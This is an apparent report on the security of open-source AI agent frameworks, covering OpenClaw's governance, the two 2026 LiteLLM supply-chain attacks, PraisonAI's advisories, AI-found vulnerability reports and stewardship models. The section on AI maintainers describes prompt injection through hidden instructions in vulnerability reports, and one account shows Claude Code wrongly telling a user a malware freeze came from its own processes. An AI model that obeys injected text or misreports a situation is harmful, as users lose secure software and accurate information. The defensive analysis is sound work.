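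The foundation probably helped from May onwards. Paid engineers are more dependable than volunteers with day jobs, and the project had to fix 24 audit findings while finishing a major release. OpenAI also helped by paying for the project's use of AI models and providing Codex Security, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities. Hiring Steinberger may have brought OpenClaw more security work than it took away. To separate these effects, the project would need to publish how long it took to fix serious flaws each month, including the months before he joined OpenAI.

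### Has OpenAI captured OpenClaw?

Hiring a project's founder can give a company much of the influence it would get from buying the project, for less money. The company gains the person who knows the code and sets its direction, without having to promise users anything, and it can truthfully say it doesn't own the project. Many open-source maintainers work for large companies without harm to their projects, but the risk of harm is greater when one person has the final say.

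Battelle (2026), in *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, argued in March that OpenAI had in effect acquired OpenClaw, and that a foundation offered little reassurance because OpenAI itself began as a non-profit. The comparison is a useful warning about promises, but OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone fork the code, although not under the same name, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could copy its best models when it changed course.

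Steinberger replies that OpenAI hired him, not OpenClaw, and that the foundation has sponsors instead of owners. Dave Morin, an investor and the first outsider to join its board, says the foundation will keep the project independent wherever Steinberger works. Both compare it to Switzerland, a neutral place where competing AI companies can work together.

The list of donors partly supports them. The University of Michigan is the largest, ahead of OpenAI, and the foundation also names Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company as major donors. Red Hat joined as a sponsor in September, as Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. But the foundation's launch announcement gives no amounts, and OpenAI provides more than cash donations. It also pays Steinberger and supplies AI models and security tools, and the audit came through its programme.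 The foundation would find it difficult to replace all of that at short notice.

OpenAI has made a vague promise to support the foundation's work to keep OpenClaw open and independent. The announcement gives no duration for this support and doesn't cover what would happen if Steinberger resigned from OpenAI or the company needed him full-time. It also doesn't list the whole board or identify the owner of the OpenClaw trademark. A project's name can matter a great deal, as AutoGen's users learned. Steinberger said from the start that he would move OpenClaw into a foundation, so it should be easy to confirm that the name went with it.

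It is also unclear who learns about vulnerabilities before the public does. Tencent's internal security team has a direct line to OpenClaw's for sharing vulnerability information. This could speed up repairs, especially if Tencent is mainly reporting flaws that its own staff have found. If OpenClaw also sends details to Tencent, the company can protect its systems while everyone else waits for a release. OpenAI is in a similar position, since its tools search OpenClaw for flaws and its employee leads the project. Early notice to some users is normal in open source. Freund, for example, privately warned Linux distributions about the XZ Utils backdoor. The foundation could remove much of the suspicion by publishing who gets early notice and what they may do with it.

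There is no public sign that OpenAI has told Steinberger to favour its products, but it could influence OpenClaw without doing so. In May, OpenClaw's security roadmap described a feature in which a second AI agent reviews risky actions in place of the user. It worked only with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so people who ran OpenClaw on another company's model didn't get that protection. The developers have since announced an opt-in review mode of their own (OpenClaw), and it is natural for Steinberger to start with the tools his colleagues build. But if this happened repeatedly, OpenClaw would gradually become safest for OpenAI's customers, even if no one had decided that it should.

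The foundation answers the charge that OpenAI owns OpenClaw well, but it responds less convincingly to the charge that Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, controls the project, because it says itself that he does. In March, This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026) presented his continued control as reassuring, which it is for users who trust him. The foundation has a technical steering committee, but users have yet to see it overrule him or handle a serious vulnerability without him.

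## LiteLLM and PraisonAI, attacked while their maintainers were present

LiteLLM and PraisonAI still had maintainers when attackers targeted them in 2026. Their cases help distinguish harm caused by a maintainer's absence from harm that can happen to any software with this much access.

LiteLLM, made by BerriAI, gives programs a single way to call more than 100 language models. Many agent frameworks and MCP servers include it, and it often runs where a company keeps its API keys for several model providers. PraisonAI is a framework for building agents, led by one developer, Mervin Praison.

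### How attackers got LiteLLM's release credentials

On 19 March 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy. Five days later, the group published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three causes of the attack on LiteLLM. The build system ran every step in one shared environment. That environment permanently held the credentials for publishing to PyPI and the Docker registries. The developers also had not pinned Trivy to a known version, so the system could install a malicious one automatically. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe the malicious Trivy read the credentials during a scan.

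The exact route is less certain. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets. But in every build log the company sampled from those five days, the job installed the previous, clean version of Trivy. The malicious version may have run in another job or on a developer's own machine. Either way, LiteLLM needed to fix the first two weaknesses, because any compromised tool in that environment could have read the same secrets.

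With a stolen publishing token, the attackers could leave LiteLLM's public code untouched and upload their files straight to PyPI.

### The events of 24 March

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload version 1.82.7, which steals credentials when a program loads LiteLLM's proxy component |
| 10:52 | They upload version 1.82.8, which does so whenever Python starts |
| 10:58 | A code editor on Callum McMahon's laptop installs 1.82.8 |
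| 11:48 | A user called isfinne posts a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page |
| 11:58 | McMahon confirms that 1.82.8 is still on PyPI and emails PyPI, then LiteLLM |
| 12:49 | The attackers close the public warning |
| 12:58–13:01 | They make 70 of the company's private repositories public |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI delete both malicious versions |

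That morning, an editor used by McMahon, an engineer at the research company FutureSearch, automatically fetched the newest version of LiteLLM because an MCP server in the editor required it. The malware then started Python, which started the malware again, until 11,000 processes froze the laptop. *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (McMahon, 2026) includes the conversation in which Claude Code helped find the cause. The agent first attributed the freeze to its own background processes and wrote that the pattern was not malware. It found the malicious file only after McMahon kept asking.

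The endless copying was a bug in the malware. It provided an early clue to the attack, as attackers' mistakes had at event-stream and XZ Utils. Without the bug, the malware could have collected credentials for much longer.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours?

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. That can't be right, because McMahon downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI 79 minutes after the first upload.

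PyPI, which quarantined the package, says the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after upload and the quarantine 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. Counting from 10:39, the first report came at 11:58, when McMahon emailed, and the quarantine began at about 13:11. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives an approximate, second-hand time of 13:38 for the quarantine. LiteLLM's advice to users was more cautious than its estimate: it told anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 that they might be affected.

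PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. FutureSearch's lower figure of 47,000 covers only 46 minutes and probably leaves out most of the exposure. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time were fetching whatever version was newest. FutureSearch also found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions.

### A warning closed from the maintainer's account

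The attackers also controlled the GitHub account of Krrish Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive, and used it to close isfinne's warning without comment an hour after it appeared. Boost Security later counted 334 comments under the warning, of which 293 were generic phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!" Most of the 123 accounts that posted them were years old and seemed to belong to real developers, whose logins the attackers had probably stolen.

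PyPI kept distributing the malware for the next 22 minutes, and anyone who checked LiteLLM's GitHub page in that time would have seen a warning that the project's leader appeared to have rejected. In *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, McMahon (2026) recognised from the closure that LiteLLM's author was very likely "fully compromised", and told readers so.

About an hour after the takeover, a new GitHub account posted a selfie in the discussion, showing someone holding a handwritten sign with the date. Boost Security could not tell whether Dholakia had posted it after losing access or the attackers had posted it to mock the investigation. Even a maintainer who is present may struggle to prove their identity once somebody else has the account.

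The usual private report to the project doesn't suit an attack like this, because on GitHub it could have gone straight to the attackers. McMahon did better by emailing PyPI first, and PyPI received 13 reports through its malware form. A researcher who suspects a malicious release should tell the registry, even if the project has an active security team.

### The new release process and the October attack

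LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. It published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, and the company's other updates describe these changes to the release process:

- Security scans and tests run in isolated environments.
- Publishing happens in a separate repository from testing, so a compromised test cannot easily reach the release credentials.
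- PyPI accepts a short-lived credential for each release instead of a permanent token, an arrangement called Trusted Publishing.
- The developers pin the versions of tools used in the build.
- LiteLLM signs its Docker images so that users can check where they came from.

These changes would probably have stopped the March attack. But on 21 October, a different route led to another malicious release, version 1.107.0.

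*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at the company put the master key to an internal tool in a public repository. The team quickly removed the key from view and noted that it had to be revoked, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool, which ran coding agents, and found a GitHub token with full control over the company's repositories. The attacker then stole the tokens of two engineers.

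LiteLLM normally required approval for a release from an account locked to a device in its office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to ship fixes more often, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the first token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

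Checking the malicious version's signature and origin wouldn't have revealed a problem either, because LiteLLM's own system had built and signed it.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Main stolen credential | PyPI publishing token | GitHub owner's token |
| How the attacker published | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's own release system |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Malicious |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
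| Downloads from PyPI | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

The October download figure comes from the security company Wiz (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models they gave access to. Removing the malware quickly was therefore not enough, because people who had installed it also had to replace their keys within hours.

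LiteLLM's team learned of the attack shortly before 13:00 UTC, and the PyPI release was frozen within about half an hour. The Docker images stayed up for nearly another hour because the team had to wake the people with access to that registry. The company then revoked all its tokens and removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation. Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a permanent stored key that an attacker could steal.

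Both attacks were possible partly because LiteLLM was active. A dormant project that runs no builds would not have downloaded the malicious Trivy or set up experimental tools with powerful tokens. But a dormant project's old credentials may remain valid for years. Staff at LiteLLM knew that a key had leaked, yet the key still worked more than four months later. If a sole maintainer leaves a publishing token on an old laptop or in a forgotten build system, there may be nobody who knows it exists.

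### PraisonAI's 120 advisories

PraisonAI's main problem was flaws in its own code. *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* (Costa, 2026) analysed 1,352 security advisories for PyPI packages from the first half of 2026. PraisonAI had 120 of them across three package names, more than any other project, and 83% of those were high or critical in severity. Thirty-eight came out on 18 June alone.

PraisonAI's 120 advisories in six months don't necessarily make it a framework to avoid, because somebody has to look for a flaw before it can have an advisory. Many of the advisories trace the problem through numbered lines of code in the same style, which suggests to Costa that researchers went through the framework systematically. All 120 list a fixed version, so someone at the project was still releasing fixes. If Praison had left in December 2025, the same flaws might have gone unrecorded, and users would have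 had no fixes.

Scrutiny from researchers explains the number of PraisonAI's advisories better than their severity. Researchers also examine the networking library aiohttp closely, but only 3% of its 29 advisories in the same period were high or critical. PraisonAI's flaws included ways to escape its sandbox and run commands on the host. The record therefore shows that PraisonAI's code was weak and that its maintainers were actively fixing it. Costa's employer, Safety, sells a vulnerability database and benefits from alarm about AI software, but Costa interprets the count fairly and does not present PraisonAI as neglected.

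The claim that every flaw has a fix needs some caution, because the version an advisory lists as fixed may still have the flaw. PraisonAI's advisory for a flaw in AgentOS, the part of PraisonAI that makes agents available over a network, listed 4.5.128 as the fixed version. According to GitLab's *GHSA-892r-p3jq-jp24* (2026), that version and later ones up to 4.6.57 still let anyone who could reach the server send messages to the agent without logging in. If the agent had access to a mailbox, a stranger could have asked it to read the mail.

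The first advisory had also described the flaw too narrowly, as a leak of the agent's instructions. GitLab rates the remaining flaw 9.8 and lists 4.6.59 as the fixed version. Updating to 4.5.128 had made users no safer from this attack, much like a failed fix in Langflow. Unlike in an abandoned project, a second report led to a second repair.

Users of these tools have very little time to install a fix. In May 2026, attackers began targeting another authentication flaw in PraisonAI within hours of its disclosure. Without an embargo, even a diligent maintainer can't write, test and release a patch that quickly.

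LiteLLM plans to go further by distributing fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that AI agents let attackers use a public patch immediately as a blueprint for an exploit. The plan should protect organisations with access to the private registry, but everyone else would remain vulnerable for longer without knowing it, and an attacker who obtained the private version could still work out the flaw. The delay should therefore be short, and LiteLLM should publish at once if it sees an attack.

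### If nobody had been there

Much of the emergency response in March did not depend on LiteLLM's staff.

| Step | Who took it in March | If LiteLLM had been abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the registry | McMahon and other users | The same people could have done it |
| Block installation | PyPI | PyPI could have done it |
| Publish an advisory | PyPI's security staff and outside researchers | They could have done it |
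| Delete the malicious versions | LiteLLM and PyPI | PyPI could have done it alone |
| Revoke the PyPI token | LiteLLM, working with PyPI | PyPI could probably have disabled it |
| Revoke GitHub, Docker and cloud credentials | LiteLLM | Each provider would have had to act separately |
| Find out how the theft happened | LiteLLM and Mandiant | Outsiders could have examined only public evidence |
| Publish a clean new version | LiteLLM, after six days | Nobody could have done it under the original name |
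| Advise users | LiteLLM, FutureSearch and others | Researchers and journalists could have done it |

The advisory is an example of work that needs no maintainer. Schaumann (2026) sent a copy to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. It credits McMahon as the reporter and Mike Fiedler, PyPI's security engineer, as the coordinator, and names nobody from LiteLLM. It tells users to replace any credentials that LiteLLM could have reached.

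PyPI can sometimes quarantine a package without waiting for its own staff. Attackers compromised the Telnyx package with the same kind of malware, and PyPI quarantined it automatically after reports from people it trusts. This still took 3 hours 42 minutes from the upload, longer than it took for LiteLLM. The system depends on somebody noticing the malware, so a malicious release of an obscure agent framework could stay available for much longer.

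Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* notes that the quarantine blocked every version of LiteLLM, including the clean ones, and prevented the maintainers from changing the project. This was useful in an emergency because it also prevented changes by anyone with a stolen token. PyPI lifted the quarantine the same day, after LiteLLM's team had taken over the response. If the package had been abandoned, PyPI would have had to choose between leaving it blocked, which would break software that depends on it, and restoring it with no one to secure the project's accounts.

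The best option would probably have been to delete the two malicious versions, disable the stolen token and refuse all further uploads. New users would then have received 1.82.6, the last version without malware. But that version had a SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys. LiteLLM says the flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. The company fixed it in 1.83.7 after a researcher reported it through its bug bounty. Without maintainers, the safest version on PyPI would have kept the flaw permanently.

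A registry can remove malicious code, but it can't repair vulnerable code. By June, LiteLLM was paying for vulnerability reports and had patched 24 flaws in four weeks, according to its *June Townhall Updates*. PyPI could not have written those patches or PraisonAI's. It could have blocked new installations of PraisonAI, but it normally reserves quarantine for malware, and a block would not have protected servers already running PraisonAI. If PraisonAI had been abandoned, its users would have had to rely on a fork for fixes.

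Users can reduce their dependence on a quick response by delaying updates. PyPI recommends setting installers to ignore any version less than about three days old. Both malicious releases of LiteLLM were gone within three hours, so this setting would have protected almost everyone who used it. The delay is dangerous when attackers exploit a flaw within hours of disclosure, but update tools such as Dependabot skip it for security fixes by default. That exception only helps if a maintainer has published a fix. Users of an abandoned package lose almost nothing by waiting, and a new version after years of silence is a reason to investigate before installing.

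## AI-found vulnerabilities when nobody answers the report

PraisonAI's maintainers kept releasing fixes while receiving a large number of reports. Many other projects now struggle with the number they receive, because AI models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities. The same models can often write fixes, which could help abandoned agent frameworks, but someone still has to judge and publish each fix.

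### Fewer false reports and many more real ones

In early 2026, maintainers complained mostly about worthless reports. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, but that some were getting hundreds at once. Each report could take a maintainer two to eight hours. Many senders couldn't answer questions about the flaws they reported, probably because an AI had done the work.

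In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) noticed a marked improvement in reports of AI-found vulnerabilities a few months into the year. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

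From 2019, the team behind the data-transfer program curl paid researchers more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The pressure* and earlier blog posts by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. In the early years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. The team stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to discourage people from inventing flaws.

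The number of reports fell for a while, but much better ones began to arrive in about March. Soon curl was getting more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate. By Robinson's figure of two to eight hours per report, one a day takes 14 to 56 hours a week. Stenberg, who works on curl full-time, was spending almost every day on them. A volunteer who maintains an agent framework in the evenings could not keep up with that many reports, even if they were all correct.

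In July, curl's maintainers accepted vulnerability reports only from paying customers. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and earlier posts, Stenberg (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he could not yet know whether attackers had benefited from it. Researchers who found a flaw that month at least knew that the team would read reports again on 3 August, but when a maintainer leaves without notice, researchers don't know when anyone will read theirs.

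Curl's response to a vulnerability report in September showed the value of having maintainers. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the first curl flaw since 2023 that the team rated high in severity. In rare conditions, a malicious server could run code on the machine of someone uploading a file. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks, and shipped the fix on 14 October along with 21 other fixes.

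Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess and fix these flaws, and accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit them.

### Two programmes that depend on maintainers

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, the programme behind OpenClaw's summer audit, in June 2026. Each engagement begins with a conversation with the maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, check every finding by hand and write patches that the maintainers can accept or refuse.

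Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, filed 51 public issues and proposed 64 changes. Maintainers had already merged 37 patches. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report.

By November, the programme covered 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. The engineers had patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had merged 472. The other 1,376, about two-thirds, were still waiting for a patch. The programme finds problems much faster than it fixes them, even with professional engineers and the newest models.

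Anthropic opened OSS Scanner in October. It regularly scans the code of projects that sign up and sends them reports that are "fully model-generated, without human review or triage" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OSS Scanner*). Anthropic skips the review because people can't do it fast enough. Between 8 October and 2 November, its list of possible vulnerabilities grew from just over 29,000 to 37,966, while the number reviewed by people rose only from about 6,000 to 6,376. Cornelißen points out that sending unreviewed reports solves Anthropic's problem, but solves the maintainers' problem only if they have time to check them.

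On 5 November, curl's team received its first batch from the service, with 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the results:

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong one had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

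curl's team classed only five of the 45 findings (11%) as vulnerabilities, whereas security firms working for Anthropic had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. curl's team also agreed that 41 (91%) were real problems but considered most of them too minor to count as vulnerabilities. The 91% is the fairer comparison, because Anthropic's figure includes real bugs that a maintainer might decline to fix, for example because they fall outside what the software is meant to protect against. Picking out the five vulnerabilities required people who knew curl. If they had all left, users might have faced a public list of 45 reported vulnerabilities with no reliable way to tell which were important.

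The two programmes differ in who checks the findings, but both leave the final steps to the maintainers:

| | Patch the Planet | OSS Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| How a project joins | Its maintainers apply | Its core maintainers send a pull request |
| Who checks the findings first | Trail of Bits engineers | Nobody |
| Who writes the patch | The engineers, with the maintainers | The maintainers, sometimes starting from the model's suggestion |
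| Who merges and releases the fix | The maintainers | The maintainers |

An abandoned project can't join either programme because there is nobody to apply. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* lists update frequency among the factors considered and describes the service as built for projects that already keep up with serious reports. That is sensible, since reports nobody reads would not help. But the service also normally excludes new projects and forks that are not clearly distinct from the original. Zoo Code, which volunteers started to keep Roo Code alive, would probably not qualify, and neither would many young agent frameworks.

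Anthropic also scans projects that have not signed up. According to Anthropic (2026), by 2 November it had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, whose maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. A message from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, gives the May figures as 1,596 reported findings and 97 known patches. The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported findings without a known patch also rose, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

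Some of the 1,452 findings that no maintainer has acknowledged are probably in abandoned projects. Others may be recent or in projects with busy maintainers, and the published totals don't separate these cases.

### An AI-written fix for an archived project

Anthropic's archived SQLite server still has no official fix for its SQL injection flaw. Suppose a developer who uses the server asks a coding agent to repair it:

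1. The agent writes a patch and a test that reproduces the attack. This is the step where AI saves the most work.
2. The developer looks for someone to review the patch. The archived repository accepts no pull requests, so the developer puts the patch in a fork and finds a volunteer. The volunteer has to guess what the original authors meant to allow, which is debatable for this flaw.
3. The developer tries to publish the fixed version. PyPI refuses uploads to the archived package, so the developer has to choose a new name.
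4. Existing users keep the old version unless they switch to the fork and change their agent's configuration.

AI eases the shortage of fixes, but a project still needs someone with the rights to release them. Human-written fixes can go unreleased too. Anthropic merged one for its Postgres server but never released it.

Other efforts will produce more fixes. Google tests AI-written patches, has its engineers review them and sends them to projects that use its bug-finding service OSS-Fuzz, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of that work. Both should help overworked maintainers, but a patch sent to an abandoned project will stay unmerged indefinitely.

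Someone who knows about a flaw can now ask a coding agent to patch the copy on their own machine, which doesn't require permission to publish releases. But the patch is lost if they reinstall the package, and it protects nobody else.

### Publishing a flaw that nobody will fix

When a maintainer doesn't answer, the researcher has to decide whether to publish. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to pass a finding to an outside coordinator if the maintainer has not replied within 15 days, and then to publish it at the normal deadline. For flaws reported from January 2027, that deadline is 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. For earlier reports, it is 90 days.

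Anthropic's disclosure deadline prevents a flaw from staying secret indefinitely, but it gives users of abandoned software less time than others. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details. An abandoned project gets neither extension, although its users need more time because they have to replace the software instead of updating it. It is also unclear from the policy whether Anthropic would hold back technical details when there is no patch. An outside coordinator can look for a lost maintainer or help write a warning, but can't publish a fixed version of the project either.

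The strongest reason to delay publishing a vulnerability is that attackers can now exploit it far faster than users respond. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Most of the projects that Miller and colleagues studied kept using packages that had been abandoned.

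But secrecy also protects users less than it used to. Stenberg assumes that other people would have found curl's 45 problems if Anthropic had not. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a dozen people reporting the same flaw to a project around the same time because they use the same tools. Attackers also have access to many of these tools and don't report the flaws they find.

Publishing is therefore usually the better choice, provided that researchers first use the waiting period to warn the registry, the owners of forks and the largest projects that depend on the code. The advisory should tell users what to do without a patch, such as which feature to turn off or which replacement to install. Researchers can publish working exploit code later, since most users don't need it to protect themselves.

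### Should AI agents maintain orphaned code?

An AI agent with release rights could deliver fixes for packages that nobody maintains. It could read vulnerability reports, write and test small repairs, and publish them under the original package name, so they would reach many people who never read an advisory. Some of these repairs would be as easy as the one for the Postgres server. The agent could be limited to security fixes.

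However, the agent would have to read text from strangers while holding the credentials for publishing software to thousands of machines. An attacker could send it a convincing report with a malicious patch, or hide instructions in the report. Jia Tan needed more than two years to gain control of XZ Utils, but a successful prompt injection might need only one message. Attackers could also attack the system that runs the agent, as LiteLLM's October attacker did.

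Honest mistakes would also be harder to catch. curl's maintainers recognised that one finding had the problem backwards, but an automated maintainer might have accepted the patch and released code with a new vulnerability. Tests might not catch this, especially if the same model wrote them with the same misunderstanding. In their first week on Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits' engineers found that models rate everything as critical unless given explicit guidance. Documents describing a project's threat model and severity rules helped most, but a departed maintainer may never have written any.

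Regular automated releases could also make an abandoned package look actively maintained, so each release would need to state that no person maintains the software.

Fully automatic releases are too risky for now for software with as much access as an agent framework. It would be safer for AI agents to search for flaws, remove duplicate reports and draft fixes, while a person accountable for the package approves every release. This could make it practical for one person to look after many small packages. But the agent should not hold the release credentials, and the reviewer would need enough time to understand each change. Otherwise, the approval would offer little more protection than Collin's review did at XZ Utils when he was exhausted.

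## Who can look after high-privilege agent code

Even if AI agents write most of the fixes for neglected software, an accountable person has to approve and publish them. That person will eventually leave too, so a project needs a steward, meaning a person or organization that takes lasting responsibility for it. Companies, foundations, volunteer groups and paid repair services have all tried to act as stewards of open-source code, with mixed results.

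### Five tests for a steward

The failures at XZ Utils, LiteLLM and elsewhere suggest what users should ask of anyone who offers to look after an agent framework:

- Can more than one vetted person publish a release? If only one can, fixes stop when that person leaves. Requiring two approvals also makes it harder for a dishonest volunteer to publish malware, though it did not stop LiteLLM's October attacker.
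- Will someone still read security reports after the current maintainers have gone? Aniszczyk and colleagues advise projects to publish their reporting rules and offer a private channel. A steward should also have several people reading that channel and replace anyone who leaves.
- Does an organisation hold the package names, web domains and trademark? Names in personal accounts can leave with their owners or become the subject of a dispute, as pyautogen did.
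- Does the steward pay someone to respond within a stated time?
- Does the project have a plan for its own end that reaches people who never read announcements?

### A single company

A company can pass most of these tests quickly, because it already has engineers, a security address and control of the names. Its main weakness is that its managers can decide to stop. In June 2025, Google announced that it was archiving Kaniko, a tool for building container images. Chainguard, which sells maintained versions of open-source software, reports that its customers found this very disruptive. The company behind Roo Code gave users 25 days' notice before moving on to a new product.

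Neither company had disappeared or lost its passwords. Both could probably have kept fixing critical flaws for a while, but they had other priorities.

Users can reduce this risk before they adopt the code. Yang and colleagues argue that an outside threat, such as a sudden licence change, becomes critical when the company that depends on the project has an internal weakness, for example if it has never decided how far to rely on a single vendor. A paying customer can ask the vendor for a minimum notice period and a year of critical fixes after the last ordinary release. People who install a free agent at home can't negotiate, so they need the vendor to promise this publicly.

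### A project's own foundation

A foundation set up for one project can keep the project's names and money separate from any employer. The release accounts can then stay where they are when the founder changes jobs. The main weakness is that the foundation may depend on the same few people and donors as the project did. The OpenClaw Foundation, for example, leaves technical decisions to a founder who works for OpenAI.

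Few frameworks are well known enough to raise money for their own staff. A smaller project can use fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing non-profit manages its money. This saves the project a lot of legal work but doesn't provide anyone to publish a fix. Jazzband, a volunteer group for Python packages, had such an arrangement with the Python Software Foundation and still relied on one person to manage access.

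### A large shared foundation

A large foundation can spread its legal and administrative costs over many projects. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, created the Agentic AI Foundation to do this for agent software. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists three founding donations:

- MCP, from Anthropic
- goose, an agent framework from the payments company Block
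- AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving coding agents instructions about a project

Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counts ten projects by October. The new ones include OpenSandbox, Alibaba's platform for running agents and their code in isolation.

The foundation model works best for settling who controls a project's name. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that it holds the trademarks and that no single member can set the direction alone. If a project's maintainers fall out, a neutral body can decide who keeps the name. AutoGen's users had no such body. However, owning a trademark doesn't give the foundation access to registry accounts, so it also needs a way to recover the accounts that publish each package.

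The foundation does much less to provide maintainers. Model Context Protocol (2025) explains that the board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project controls its technical direction and daily work. MCP's maintainers stayed the same after the move. This protects projects from sponsor interference, but joining the foundation does not by itself add anyone to answer vulnerability reports. For example, Anthropic's archived Postgres server still had no fixed release on npm four months after MCP joined.

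### How Ingress NGINX ran out of maintainers

MCP's announcement names Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers, as another project under the same neutral stewardship. One Kubernetes project, Ingress NGINX, directed incoming web traffic to those applications. According to Datadog research cited in Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026), about half of cloud native environments (systems built with tools like Kubernetes) relied on it. Yet for several years only one or two people maintained it, in their free time.

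Ingress NGINX's maintainers repeatedly asked for help. In 2024, they announced that they would wind the project down and build a replacement, InGate. According to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025), even that announcement did not attract more people to either project, and InGate never became mature enough to use. In November 2025, Kubernetes announced that all maintenance of Ingress NGINX would end in March 2026.

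In January 2026, two Kubernetes committees wrote that it was no longer reasonable or even possible to maintain Ingress NGINX, even if resources became available. They blamed accumulated shortcuts and early design decisions. For example, the software let users insert their own configuration commands, which had once seemed helpful but later became a serious security flaw. Tabitha Sable, who co-chairs Kubernetes' security group, once called the project "a never-ending CVE piñata", according to The Stack's *There is no number of maintainers of dedicated engineers*.

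A steward therefore needs to find help while the code is still repairable. Agent frameworks could easily become unrepairable too, because many attract users with flexible plugins and broad permissions that are hard to restrict later. Ingress NGINX also resembled an agent in how much it could access. According to Kubernetes' security advisory for CVE-2026-3288, a default installation could read every password and key stored in the cluster, the group of servers that Kubernetes manages.

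Kubernetes archived Ingress NGINX on 24 March, according to Patch Day Alert's *Ingress-nginx got archived in March. The first critical CVE arrived in May*, a post on a small security blog. On 13 May, a serious flaw became public in NGINX, the web server built into Ingress NGINX. NGINX's developers released a patch that day, but nobody remained to include it in an official release of Ingress NGINX. Attackers began exploiting the flaw in NGINX three days later. Crashing a server would usually have been easier than taking it over, and users could avoid the flaw by rewriting parts of their configuration.

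Kubernetes continued some of a steward's work. *Ingress-nginx final releases* (Strong, 2026) explains that its security committee would still issue CVE numbers for flaws in code written by Kubernetes contributors, and that maintainers of forks could request them too. The committee would not publish patches. Similarly, *Archived Projects*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (the part of the Linux Foundation responsible for Kubernetes), says that the Linux Foundation continues to host whole projects after they are archived. This prevents a stranger from simply taking over a project's name, but it doesn't give users fixes.

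The committees bluntly warned users that staying with Ingress NGINX would leave them open to attack, and gave a command to check whether they were running it. But existing copies kept working, so anyone who missed the warning had no obvious reason to check. Four months' notice was also short for some users, because none of the alternatives was a direct replacement.

### Volunteer groups that adopt packages

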